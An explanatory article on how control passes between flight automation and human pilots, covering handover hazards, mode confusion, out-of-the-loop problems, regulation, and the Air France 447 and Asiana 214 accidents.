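# Handing control between autonomous software and a human pilot: what goes wrong and how designers respond

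## Who is flying, and how control changes hands

On a typical airline flight, the pilots steer by hand for a few minutes after takeoff and a few more before landing. For the rest of the flight, software moves the controls while the pilots choose its targets and watch the results. Control therefore changes hands more than once, nearly always without trouble, but occasionally the change itself endangers the aircraft. The software may disengage when nobody is ready to fly, take over unexpectedly, or be doing something other than what the pilot believes. Engineers call an arrangement *mixed initiative* if either the human or the software may start a handover. Airliners have worked this way for decades, and so do military test aircraft that a neural network can fly.

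### What the software controls

An airliner has several automatic systems with different jobs. The autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail to hold a heading, a height, a rate of climb or a programmed route. The autothrottle sets engine thrust, often to hold a speed the pilot has selected. On many aircraft, the pilot can use either one without the other. Lowering the nose also makes an aircraft speed up, so control of speed can pass from the autothrottle to the autopilot and back during a flight.

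A flight control computer operates at a lower level than the autopilot. In a "fly-by-wire" aircraft, the pilot's stick sends an electrical signal to this computer, which works out how far to move each control surface and may limit a command that would stall or overstress the aircraft. The computer works throughout the flight, including the parts that pilots call manual, so a good deal of software remains between the pilot and the control surfaces when the autopilot is off.

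An *autonomy agent* is software that chooses and issues flight commands itself, and even a plain autopilot is one. In *Beware of Agents when Flying Aircraft*, Javaux, Masson and De Keyser (1994) sorted cockpit equipment by how well a pilot can predict what it will do. Switching on the seat-belt sign has one fixed effect. Lowering the landing gear starts a sequence that depends only on conditions at the start. An agent also runs through a sequence, but changing conditions can alter it along the way, so the pilot cannot predict the outcome from the starting conditions alone. They counted simple attitude stabilisers as agents, along with the flight management system, the computer that can steer an airliner along a programmed route from takeoff through landing. They argued that some of the trouble in modern cockpits came from designers giving agents interfaces suited to equipment with one fixed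 effect, such as the seat-belt sign.

A neural network trained to fly is also an agent in this sense, but nobody wrote its rules. Engineers specify an autopilot's behaviour setting by setting and can say beforehand how it should respond to a given input. A network's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts a large set of numbers until the resulting commands score well, usually in simulated flight. Engineers learn how the network behaves in an unfamiliar situation largely by testing it in one, and there may be no list of settings for a pilot to consult. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, note that people still have to give such agents goals and make the decisions whose consequences the software cannot predict accurately.

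### Four directions and five steps

In a *handover* the party now flying starts the change and gives control up. In a *takeover* the other party starts the change and acquires control. Either party can be the human or the software, which makes four cases:

- The pilot gives. She presses a button and the autopilot begins to fly.
- The pilot takes. She presses the disconnect button, or on some aircraft pushes the control column hard enough to override the autopilot.
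- The software gives. The autopilot disconnects, perhaps because a sensor has failed or because the aircraft has left the range of conditions for which engineers designed the autopilot.
- The software takes. A protective system overrides the pilot to prevent a crash, or lands the aircraft because the pilot has collapsed.

Two human pilots sharing a cockpit face a similar problem, and aviation has a settled procedure for it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) attributes numerous accidents to confusion over who had control, particularly between students and instructors. The magazine Flying points out that such confusion can leave nobody flying the aircraft, or both pilots trying to. The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) recommends a spoken formula. The instructor says "You have the flight controls", the student answers "I have the flight controls", and the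 instructor repeats the first sentence. The exchange includes a visual check that the other person is holding the controls. A student handing control back keeps flying until the instructor has said "I have the flight controls", so that someone is always flying the aircraft.

Set out in full, a sound transfer between any two parties has five steps:

1. Request: one party proposes the change.
2. Readiness check: someone establishes that the receiver is able to fly, and that the aircraft is in a state the receiver can manage.
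3. Consent: the party that did not make the request agrees.
4. Transfer: the receiver's inputs start to move the aircraft and the giver's inputs stop.
5. Confirmation: both parties verify who now has control.

In the FAA's procedure, the instructor's first sentence is the request, the student's reply is the consent, and the repetition and the look across are the confirmation. The instructor judges whether the student is ready without using a set phrase, having briefed them before the flight and sat beside them since.

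According to the FAA's handbook for instructors, an instructor in an emergency should take the controls and calmly announce it, without waiting for the student to agree. The instructor should also get the student's hands completely off the controls, because a frightened student can be strong enough to fight for them. Whoever takes over in an emergency may therefore have to skip getting consent, but still needs to take full control and tell the other person.

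Conventional autopilots follow the five steps more closely when taking control than when returning it. When a pilot tries to engage one, it typically checks its own sensors and computers, does not engage if a check fails, and lights an indicator once it is flying. When it returns control, it usually makes no comparable check on the pilot. It sounds a warning and disconnects, whether or not anyone has a hand on the controls.

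### Three hazards on one invented flight

A pilot might be alone at night in a small cargo aircraft with the autopilot and autothrottle on. As ice builds up on the left wing and reduces its lift, the autopilot keeps the wings level by moving the ailerons, the hinged panels that roll the aircraft, further and further.

Suppose the autopilot nears the limit of what it can do and shows a message asking the pilot to take over. She puts down her chart, takes hold of the controls and presses a button to accept. The autopilot had been using aileron to hold the aircraft level, and she doesn't know how much, so the aircraft rolls sharply left. This is a *premature handover*, in which control passes before the receiver is ready, or before the aircraft is in a state the receiver can manage. Request, consent and transfer all took place, but the readiness check failed because the exchange included no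 information about the aileron.

Now suppose that she is flying by hand and descends towards a valley she knows well. A terrain-protection system computes that she will hit the ridge and pulls the nose up without her consent. She did not know that it could do this, so she takes it for a fault and pushes forward against it. This is a *forced transition*, a change of control that the party gaining or losing control neither asked for nor expected. The system may well have been right about the ridge, but her resistance is dangerous either way.

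In the last version, she levels off, presses the button to engage the autothrottle and goes back to her chart. The button does not register, so, unlike in the other two versions, no transfer takes place. She believes the software is holding her speed, but the engines stay at the low power she left them at and the aircraft slows. The hazard is a *mistaken belief about the system's state*. The missing step is confirmation, since neither she nor the display established whether she or the software was controlling the throttles.

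Real events rarely fit only one category. An autopilot that disconnects without warning in heavy icing causes both a premature handover and a forced transition, and a pilot who has not noticed also holds the mistaken belief that the autopilot is still flying.

### Mode confusion

Pilots can also be wrong about the software when it is on and working correctly. A *mode* is a software setting that determines what the software controls and how it responds to inputs. *Mode confusion* occurs when the pilot thinks the software is in a different mode from the one it is actually in. Researchers first studied the resulting errors on simple devices such as word processors, where the same key does different things in different modes. These devices acted only in response to input, so nothing went wrong until a confused user did something.

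Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, argued that this older idea no longer covered the cockpit. A flight management system changes modes when the pilot commands it, but also when the aircraft reaches a preset height or when the software acts to prevent an unsafe condition. The aviation safety magazine HindSight (2024) gives the everyday example of "altitude capture", the change from climbing to level flight as the aircraft reaches its assigned height. A pilot can therefore make an error by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods used the term *mode awareness* for the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

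The designs they examined made this hard. One system offered at least five ways to change altitude, at different levels of automation. In another cockpit, pilots entered either a rate or an angle of descent through the same display. The entries for 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost alike, and pilots could tell them apart only by checking a separate mode indication.

Sarter and Woods had twenty airline pilots fly a mission in a part-task simulator, which reproduces some of a cockpit's systems, and planted events to test how well the pilots understood the automation. One event was an aborted takeoff, in which the pilot has to cut power and stop on the runway. Sixty-five per cent of the pilots did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling thrust, so they did not disconnect it to get full manual control. A few of these pilots could describe the active modes correctly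 in the debriefing, so they had the knowledge but had not been able to use it in time. Four of the twenty managed the automation entirely correctly, but one of them said he had only followed the standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. When the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway failed late in an approach, about half the pilots did not know how the flight management system would respond.

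Because the scenario was designed to find gaps and the sample was small, these figures cannot show how often such errors happen on ordinary flights, and cockpits have changed since 1993. The experiment does establish that working airline pilots could lose track of which system was controlling the throttles during a manoeuvre that allows only seconds. Sarter and Woods traced the difficulty to pilots' faulty understanding of how the modes work, which points towards training, and to displays that give little sign of what the automation is doing, which is a matter for designers.

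One remedy they considered was "management by consent", under which every member of the team, human and machine, must agree to an input before it takes effect. They objected that automation is supposed to relieve the crew, and a crew that has to approve every input gets little relief. A designer therefore has to choose which inputs are worth interrupting the crew for.

### Out of the loop

People who control a machine directly are "in the loop" because they act, see the effect and adjust. A person who has been monitoring instead of flying and has lost track of the aircraft's state is *out of the loop*. The classic account of how this happens is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about factories and power plants, with some examples from aviation. She started from the observation that designers who regard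 the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks include monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and she gave several reasons why monitoring is poor preparation for taking over.

Manual skill fades with disuse, especially the fine judgement of how much to move a control and when. A once-expert operator who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. The operator then cannot easily tell whether the oscillation comes from the original fault or from their own corrections. Yet takeovers tend to happen when something is already wrong, when the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

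Operators also need time to build up knowledge of the present situation. Bainbridge reported that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. This gave them a set of predictions and half-made decisions that they could not get from a glance at the instruments. An operator who must act immediately has very little information to work with.

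Bainbridge also wrote, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but someone must notice when the alarm system fails. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault can no longer be controlled, as the autopilot did with the ice on the invented flight. She added that a person cannot check in real time a computer that was installed because it decides faster and uses more data than people do, and called the monitor's job "an impossible task". The most reliable systems, which need a human least often, may therefore require the most spending on training.

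Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and plant experience, and did not measure takeovers herself. Later psychologists described the problem in terms of *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to come next. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* cites Endsley and Kiris (1995) for the claim that people whom automation has taken out of the loop lose both situation awareness and manual skill, and may perform badly if they have to resume control after a breakdown. On this view the two losses are separate, so a pilot who flew manually yesterday can still be out of the loop today after an hour of watching the automation. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, link being out of the loop to the mind's ordinary tendency to wander during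 a dull task.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* describes the problem as still difficult to quantify after decades of research. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* found few systematic tests of how the degree of automation affects people's performance, and their results were mixed. They do not consistently support many researchers' assumption that a moderate degree of automation works best because it keeps the person involved. Giving work back to the pilot is therefore not certain to cure inattention, although Wang and Pinto cite evidence that performance degrades when workload is low.

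How much this matters in a particular cockpit depends on the time available. Bainbridge sorted failures by speed. If a process gets out of control within a few seconds, only a reliable automatic response can deal with it. If it can be left for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. Between the two, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised on a realistic simulator until they can perform them without thinking. She counted aircraft among the slower processes, at least compared with nuclear reactors, but a pilot close to the ground may have only seconds. The *time budget* is the interval between the first usable warning of a handover and the last moment at which the receiver can still prevent harm. A pilot who has only been monitoring spends the first part of it finding out what the aircraft is doing.

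## Air France 447: the autopilot disconnects without warning

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, four minutes and 23 seconds after its autopilot disconnected. All 228 people aboard died. An alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected, but the pilots had no warning beforehand. Neither had asked for control or expected it, so this was both a premature handover and a forced transition.

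The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigators. They took almost two years to find the wreckage, at a depth of 3,900 metres, and recover the flight recorders.

### How ice removed the speed readings

An aircraft calculates its airspeed from two pressures. A Pitot probe, a tube facing into the airflow, measures the pressure of the oncoming air, and other sensors measure the pressure of the air around the aircraft. The bigger the difference, the faster the aircraft is flying. The A330 has three Pitot probes, which supply three separate computers.

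The probes are heated, but at high altitude ice crystals can enter a probe faster than its heater can melt them. The measured pressure then drops, and so does the calculated speed. In the BEA's example, an A330 flying at 272 knots shows 97 knots, and its altitude reading drops by about 300 feet. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three airspeed readings. If one reading differs too much from the others, they reject it and average the remaining two. If those two disagree, the computers reject both, because they have no way to determine which is right. A separate check responds if the speed in use falls by more than 30 knots in one second. This system handles a single faulty probe well, but ice can block all three at about the same time.

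### The first minute

At about 02:00 Universal Time, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The monitoring pilot was 37 and had 6,547. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet and about 275 knots in light turbulence, with the autopilot and automatic thrust on.

The autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05, after two of the three speed readings had dropped sharply. The third reading failed a few seconds later. The automatic thrust then disconnected, leaving the engines at their existing power.

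The flight control computers also changed their *control law*, the rules that turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The A330's "normal law" limits the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the airflow over the wing breaks down and the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Normal law prevents a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Flight 447 changed to an "alternate law", which has a stall warning instead of that protection. Sideways stick movements also began to drive the roll controls directly instead of commanding a rate of roll, so the aircraft handled differently from usual when the pilot took over.

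A gust rolled the aircraft to the right just as the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying said "I have the controls" and moved the stick left and back. He then made large roll inputs, more or less from one limit to the other, and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. A simulation for BEA showed that the climb came mainly from his inputs. If he had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and height.

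At 02:10:16 the monitoring pilot said "we've lost the speeds" and mentioned alternate law. He noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but the aircraft kept climbing through 37,000 feet. By 02:10:36 the left-hand speed display was correct again and read 223 knots, a loss of about 50 knots. At 02:10:49 the nose was a little over 6 degrees up, the roll was under control and the wing had not stalled.

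### The stall, and the alarm that stopped

Two seconds later, at about 37,500 feet, the stall warning began sounding continuously. The pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled back again. The aircraft started to shake, probably because of disturbed airflow over the wing. The horizontal tail, which the computers adjust automatically, moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there. All three speed displays recovered and showed 185 knots. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

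The crew could still have prevented the stall by lowering the nose when the continuous warning began. By that reckoning, they had at least 46 seconds to act.

At 02:11:37 the monitoring pilot said "controls to the left" and took control. The pilot flying took it back almost immediately without saying anything. Neither used the full spoken exchange the FAA recommends, and late in the descent both pilots were moving their sticks at the same time.

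The captain returned at about 02:11:42. Within seconds the aircraft was at 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The stall warning then stopped after sounding for 54 seconds, although the aircraft was still stalled.

The stall warning depended on the angle-of-attack sensors, which need enough airflow to give a valid reading. The software ignored these sensors whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, to avoid false alarms. Flight 447 was falling so steeply that its probes registered very little speed, and the alarm stopped. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down about half a minute later, the angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the alarm restarted. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it would have seemed to cause the stall to anyone judging by the alarm alone.

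The alarm restarted ten times before the crash. The US Department of Transportation (2013) advises that the tone for a time-critical warning, such as a stall warning, should normally repeat until the condition ends. The A330's software could not guarantee this because it treated missing data the same way as a safe angle of attack.

### What the crew could know

The software worked as designed throughout, but several of its actions produced misleading displays. The *flight director*, a pair of bars on the main display, shows the pilot which way to steer to follow a path the software has computed. The bars vanished when the airspeed readings became invalid and reappeared by themselves whenever two readings agreed.

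| Time | What the software did | What the crew could see or hear |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | Disconnected the autopilot because the speeds disagreed | An alarm and a message that the autopilot was off |
| 02:10:08 | Disconnected automatic thrust and held engine power constant | A message, with a chime every five seconds |
| 02:10:10 to 02:10:19 | Sounded two short stall warnings, then stopped because false low speeds had raised the alarm threshold | Two bursts of under a second, with no display of the angle of attack |
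| 02:10:26 to 02:10:36 | Restored the flight director with a climb of 6,000 feet per minute as its target | Bars guiding the pilot towards a steep climb |
| 02:10:47 to 02:11:40 | Restored it again with a target of 1,400 feet per minute | Bars still guiding the pilot towards a climb as the aircraft stalled |
| About 02:11:45 | Stopped the stall warning because the measured speeds were too low | No alarm, although the altitude was falling rapidly |

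The speed display has an arrow that predicts the speed ten seconds ahead. It probably pointed towards acceleration around the time the continuous stall warning began, because the measured speed had jumped when a probe cleared and the software treated the jump as real. A pilot who saw the arrow could have feared that the aircraft was going too fast, which pilots regard as a serious danger, according to the BEA. Nobody can establish whether the pilot acted on the arrow or followed the bars.

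The crew did have some reliable information. Their displays showed the aircraft's pitch, the altimeter was wrong by only a few hundred feet, and the monitoring pilot could see that they were climbing. But no message identified the fault. The cockpit screen listed the systems that had failed, and the pilots had to work out that unreliable speed readings were the common cause. The procedure for that fault begins with setting a known pitch and thrust, which the pilot must do from memory.

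Both copilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but neither started the procedure for it. The BEA cites research showing that people with a heavy workload can fail to register an alarm, especially when it conflicts with what they see.

The investigators studied thirteen similar events on A330s and A340s. The autopilot disconnected in every one, and none of the crews appeared to apply the procedure. Four crews did not recognise that the speeds were unreliable. No aircraft left its safe range of flight, because the pilots generally held a normal cruising attitude or descended. Failure to apply the procedure therefore cannot by itself explain the loss of flight 447. The prolonged nose-up inputs were much more unusual, but not unique. On a TAM flight in 2003, which was not one of the thirteen, both pilots pulled up after the autopilot disconnected,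 and the nose reached 13 degrees before they recovered.

### Should the autopilot have let go?

Autopilots disconnect when their data are bad because they could otherwise steer the aircraft into danger. A given movement of the tail surfaces has much more effect at 270 knots than at 100, so an autopilot relying on a false reading of 100 may move them too far. In two of the thirteen events, the crew switched the autopilot back on when two speed readings agreed but were both wrong. In two others, the automatic thrust stayed on and engine speed swung between 48 and 100 per cent. A pilot can also use information the software lacks, such as the sound of ice hitting the aircraft.

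The argument against handing over immediately is that the pilots' own procedure does not need an airspeed. They set a known pitch and thrust, then work out which readings to trust. Ice in a Pitot probe does not affect the inertial sensors that measure pitch, so software could in principle hold the same settings for the minute or two that a blockage usually lasts. An immediate handover gives the job to people who have only been monitoring, when Bainbridge argued they are least prepared. In some emergencies nobody can take over, as on Lufthansa flight 1140, where the only pilot in the cockpit was incapacitated.

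A temporary pitch-holding mode would have its own risks. The software would have to distinguish a blocked probe from similar faults, and engineers would have to show that a fixed pitch and thrust were safe in each case. The mode could also delay the pilots' discovery that something was wrong. Still, the main reason to disconnect is to avoid steering by false speeds. That does not require the software to give up all control at once, or to do so without the pilot's acknowledgement. Geiselman has proposed adding such an acknowledgement to disconnection.

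### Autopilots that hide a problem

Flight 447 was flying normally when the autopilot disconnected. In other cases, the autopilot has masked a worsening problem before disconnecting, as with the ice on the invented cargo flight.

The US General Aviation Joint Safety Committee (GAJSC) brings together the FAA and the aviation industry to reduce accidents in private and other non-airline flying. Excessive reliance on automation was the theme of its public outreach for November 2025, according to GAJSC's *Overreliance on Automation*. In a briefing dated 16 November and reported by AVweb, the committee warned that ice, fuel imbalances and faulty sensor inputs may go unnoticed while the autopilot holds heading or altitude. It advised pilots to learn to disconnect the automation quickly and to practise flying by hand.

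An earlier fact sheet, GAJSC's *CFIT/Automation Overreliance*, describes pilots flying at night who failed to notice ice until the autopilot could no longer hold altitude and disconnected. Ice adds drag and reduces lift, so an autopilot holding altitude has to keep raising the nose. Unless someone adds power, the aircraft slows towards a stall while the altimeter stays steady. The autopilot can also hide a fuel imbalance between the wings until it can no longer keep them level.

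The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a pilot who lost control in icing but recovered in time to make an emergency landing. The aircraft's handbook set a minimum speed of 130 knots in ice and required the pilot to disconnect the autopilot every ten minutes to check for hidden imbalance. Autopilot data showed that the pilot had not done so and that the speed was below 100 knots just before the loss of control. AOPA's *FAA issues SAIB for stall warnings in icing conditions* reports a recommendation that pilots of small aircraft in ice disconnect the autopilot at least every five minutes. The pilot is then ready for the disconnection, and any imbalance is probably still small.

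It is unclear how often masking causes accidents. The committee estimates that general aviation has about 40 accidents a year in which a pilot unintentionally flies a controllable aircraft into the ground or an obstacle, and that about half are fatal. This estimate, which also appears in the earlier fact sheet, does not show how many of the accidents involved an autopilot. It also excludes aircraft that were out of control when they hit the ground, as might well happen after a masked ice build-up.

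### What the US rule requires

The US rule on autopilots and automatic thrust in airliners and other large aircraft is 14 CFR 25.1329. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA, in proposing the rule, pointed to four business-jet incidents involving autopilot disconnection or improper pilot procedures that could easily have been accidents. The current text, in eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, dates from 2006, a year after the flight 447 aircraft entered service. It sets these requirements for disengagement:

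- **Alerts:** After the autopilot disengages, each pilot must receive a timely visual and auditory warning that is distinct from all others in the cockpit. After automatic thrust disengages, each pilot must receive a caution, a lower level of alert.
- **Normal conditions:** Disengagement may cause only a "minor transient", a disturbance that does not significantly reduce safety margins and that the crew can easily handle.
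- **Rare or abnormal conditions:** Disengagement may cause a "significant transient", which can greatly reduce safety margins and even cause non-fatal injuries. Recovery must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

These requirements would have done little for flight 447. The alert comes after disengagement, so the pilot gets no advance notice. The software does not have to check that anyone is ready to fly, wait for an acknowledgement or show why it disconnected. The rule also defines a transient as a disturbance that neither the crew's inputs nor the environment accounts for. On flight 447 a gust caused the first roll and the pilot's inputs caused most of what followed, so the disconnection would probably have met the limit on transients. It is less clear how the definition applies to a sudden roll caused by ice whose effects the autopilot had been masking.

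The rule also assumes that the pilot starts to correct a malfunction "within a reasonable period of time", without giving a number of seconds. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) describes one acceptable way for manufacturers to show compliance. The rule does not cover light aircraft of the kind in the GAJSC's warnings.

### Surprise, startle and faded skill

Psychologists distinguish surprise from startle. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens, and resolving it takes mental effort. Startle is a physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. A loud but expected noise can startle someone without surprising them.

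*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) tested twenty airline pilots in a moving simulator. The pilots averaged almost 7,000 flying hours, and eight had mainly flown the A330. Each first practised recovering from eight dangerous situations, four of them stalls. Each pilot then flew the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not, and half had the unexpected one first. A simulated tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the nose-up trim increased without the pilots noticing.

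For the expected stall, the researchers told the pilots it would come as they passed a landmark. For the unexpected one, they said the next exercise was about spatial disorientation, and they asked the pilots for a rating on a motion-sickness scale just as the stall began. They checked whether each pilot had completed four parts of the recovery, such as starting with a nose-down input and maintaining it for long enough. The pilots had significantly more difficulty following the procedure when the stall was unexpected.

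This happened even though they had practised stall recovery in the same session, so pilots who last practised months earlier might do worse. However, the pilots in the study also looked away from the instruments for the sickness rating, so distraction may account for some of the difference. They were already flying by hand, whereas the crew of flight 447 had to deal with the surprise and take over from the autopilot.

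Landman and colleagues cite other experiments with similar results. Casner, Geven and Williams found in a 2013 study that pilots had trouble applying learned procedures to unexpected events and took longer to respond, but did not check how surprised the pilots were. Ledegang and Groen found that pilots struggled to recover from a stall without a refresher beforehand, which suggests that stall-recovery skill fades or was never secure.

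Bainbridge's warning about fading manual skill also has support within aviation. AIN's *Don't Let Autoflight Bring You Down* (2024) quotes a study's conclusion that many pilots rely too much on automation and are "deficient in fundamental hand-flying skills". Advisers on pilot training wrote the article, and they say their own fieldwork supports the study's conclusion.

Long-haul pilots can get little practice flying by hand. In the six months before flight 447, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours, with 18 takeoffs and 16 landings. On flight 447, the crew switched on the autopilot about four minutes after leaving Rio. If the pilot flew by hand for five minutes on each takeoff and landing, he had less than three hours of manual flying in half a year, probably none of it at cruising altitude. This estimate does not measure his skill, but it shows that total flying hours are a poor measure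 of recent manual practice.

### Changes to equipment and training

In 2009 the European Aviation Safety Agency required operators of A330s and A340s to replace the type of Pitot probe used on the accident aircraft. BEA made 41 safety recommendations on subjects including pilot training, simulators, cockpit design and certification. Better probes make this kind of disconnection less likely, and the training changes also apply to disconnections with other causes.

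By 2015 both the European agency and the FAA were recommending that training in recovery from dangerous situations include surprise and startle. Under the FAA's stall procedure from that year, pilots first disconnect the automation and lower the nose, then add thrust only as needed. On flight 447 the pilot had selected full thrust and raised the nose. AIN suggests that airlines have pilots fly departures by hand instead of requiring them to engage the autopilot at 500 or 1,000 feet.

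Pilots who know which emergency is coming in training can rehearse the response without learning to recognise the problem. Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) therefore studied unpredictable and varied simulator scenarios in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*. Landman told Dolan (2018) that pilots trained this way seemed to build better mental models, which reduced confusion and improved their performance when surprised.

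Trainers disagree about whether pilots should let a simulated stall develop. Some worry that waiting teaches pilots to ignore alarms, while others think pilots need to feel how a stall progresses. Landman (2023) compared the two methods with forty airline pilots and concluded that feeling the stall progress improved their later performance, even though it meant departing from the procedure. The pilots who waited were also better at recognising the signs of a stall, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

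## Asiana 214: the pilots believe the automation is holding the speed

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall just short of its runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people aboard died and 49 had serious injuries. The weather was clear and the automation worked as designed. A little over a minute before the impact, the pilot flying had pulled the thrust levers back to idle, expecting the autothrottle to add power once the aircraft slowed to the speed he had selected. But pulling the levers back put the autothrottle into a mode in which it no longer controlled the engines, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

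The crew of Air France 447 knew within seconds that the autopilot had disconnected, but on flight 214 the change in the automation set off no alarm and appeared only as a new word on a display. The official account is the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). James Albright, who runs a website for pilots, reproduces long extracts from it, including the timeline and the interviews with Asiana's pilots.

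### Two ways to hold a speed

The 777's automation holds a selected speed with either thrust or the nose, depending on the mode. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and vertical path, according to Boeing researchers whom AeroSafety World (2008) quotes. Three settings matter here:

- In vertical speed mode (V/S), the autopilot holds a selected rate of descent. The autothrottle is in speed mode (SPD) and adjusts the thrust to hold the speed.
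- In flight level change mode (FLCH), the aircraft climbs or descends to a selected altitude. The autopilot holds the speed with the nose, while the autothrottle, in thrust mode (THR), sets the power for the climb or descent.
- In HOLD, the autothrottle cuts power to the motors that move the thrust levers. The levers stay where they are until the pilot moves them.

The autothrottle enters HOLD during an FLCH descent when the levers reach idle, and during any FLCH climb or descent if the pilot overrides them by hand. Roger Cox explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that Boeing added HOLD so pilots could adjust the thrust briefly by moving the levers, instead of disconnecting the autothrottle as they had to on older aircraft. A pilot who moves the levers in FLCH takes over control of the thrust, whether or not he means to.

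### How the speed fell

The pilot flying was a captain with 9,684 flying hours, but he had flown the 777 for only 33.5 hours outside the simulator. The instructor beside him had 3,208 hours in the 777 and was supervising a trainee for the first time. A relief first officer watched from the seat behind them. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to this runway was out of service, so the pilots had to judge their descent from cockpit displays and red and white lights by the runway.

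The pilots were soon too high. A controller had asked them to keep to 180 knots until five miles from the runway, and the settings they used to slow the aircraft also reduced its rate of descent. At five miles they were about 400 feet above the intended path and still had to lose speed. Test pilots from Boeing and the FAA later tried the approach from that point in a simulator and could not stabilise it by 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's limits on descent rate.

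The pilot flying then selected FLCH, apparently to descend faster. He had already set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they abandoned the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the software began a climb. Three seconds later he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back, overriding the autothrottle. The autothrottle changed to HOLD as the levers reached idle.

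| Time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Selected speed (knots) | Autothrottle | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:26 | 1,550 | 172 | 152 | SPD to THR | Pilot flying selects FLCH |
| 11:26:29 | 1,500 | 169 | 152 | THR | He disconnects the autopilot |
| 11:26:33 | 1,300 to 1,500 | 165 to 169 | 152 | THR to HOLD | Levers reach idle |
| 11:26:38 | 1,300 | 165 | 137 | HOLD | He selects the landing speed |
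| 11:27:15 | 500 | 137 | 137 | HOLD | Speed reaches the target, with engines still at idle |
| 11:27:24 | 331 | 130 | 137 | HOLD | Runway lights show the aircraft slightly low |
| 11:27:31 | 219 | 122 | 137 | HOLD | Runway lights show it far too low |
| 11:27:39 | 124 | 114 | 137 | HOLD | Low-speed alert sounds |
| 11:27:47 | 39 | 103 | 137 | THR | Engines accelerate after the instructor pushes the levers forward |

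The aircraft hit the seawall at 11:27:50.

The instructor had just set the flaps when the word HOLD appeared in green on the *flight mode annunciator*, a strip at the top of each pilot's main display. A green box surrounded the word for the first ten seconds, while the crew selected the landing speed and began to turn off the flight directors. None of the three pilots remembered seeing the mode change.

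On visual approaches, Asiana pilots had an informal habit of turning both flight directors off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. With the autopilot disconnected, turning both off returns the autothrottle to SPD, an effect that Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*. The instructor turned off only the left flight director. If he had turned off both, the autothrottle would have resumed holding the speed, and the crew might never have known that it had stopped.

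The low-speed alert came about 11 seconds before impact. The pilots could probably still have abandoned the landing and climbed away (a "go-around") if they had begun at that moment, but not much later. By then, the speed display had shown a speed below the target for about 24 seconds. The instructor recalled noticing 120 knots at about 200 feet and thinking that the autothrottle might not be working. He pushed the thrust levers forward roughly ten seconds later, but jet engines take several seconds to build up thrust from idle.

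The alert came so late because its designers meant it to prevent stalls in cruise, where a pilot has height to spare. The NTSB suggested that an alert for the approach may need to account for speed, height and the time the engines take to respond.

### What the pilots expected

The pilot flying told investigators he believed the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed while it was on. If a pilot moved the levers and then let go, it would resume control. He thought it didn't matter whether he had pressed FLCH, because he was flying by hand. He also expected the software to apply full power at a minimum speed, as it does on the Airbus A320, which he had flown as a captain.

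The 777 has a feature, which pilots call "wakeup", that engages the autothrottle when the speed stays below a threshold for one second, but it does not work in HOLD. With the flaps set for landing, the threshold was 124 knots, 8 knots below the reference landing speed of 132 knots. The aircraft's recorded speed fell to 124 knots about 20 seconds before impact, early enough for a go-around. According to Cox, wakeup would have brought the speed back to 137 knots.

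Other pilots shared the misunderstanding. In the interviews that Albright reproduces, investigators described a similar sequence of selections to instructors at Asiana and asked which mode would result. One wrongly predicted SPD, another did not know, and two correctly answered HOLD. The airline's chief 777 pilot knew that HOLD gave no low-speed protection. He said this was in Boeing's manual but not in Asiana's training course. A ground instructor had seen the autothrottle fail to hold speed on three flights and mentioned it to students, including the accident pilot, as an "anomaly".

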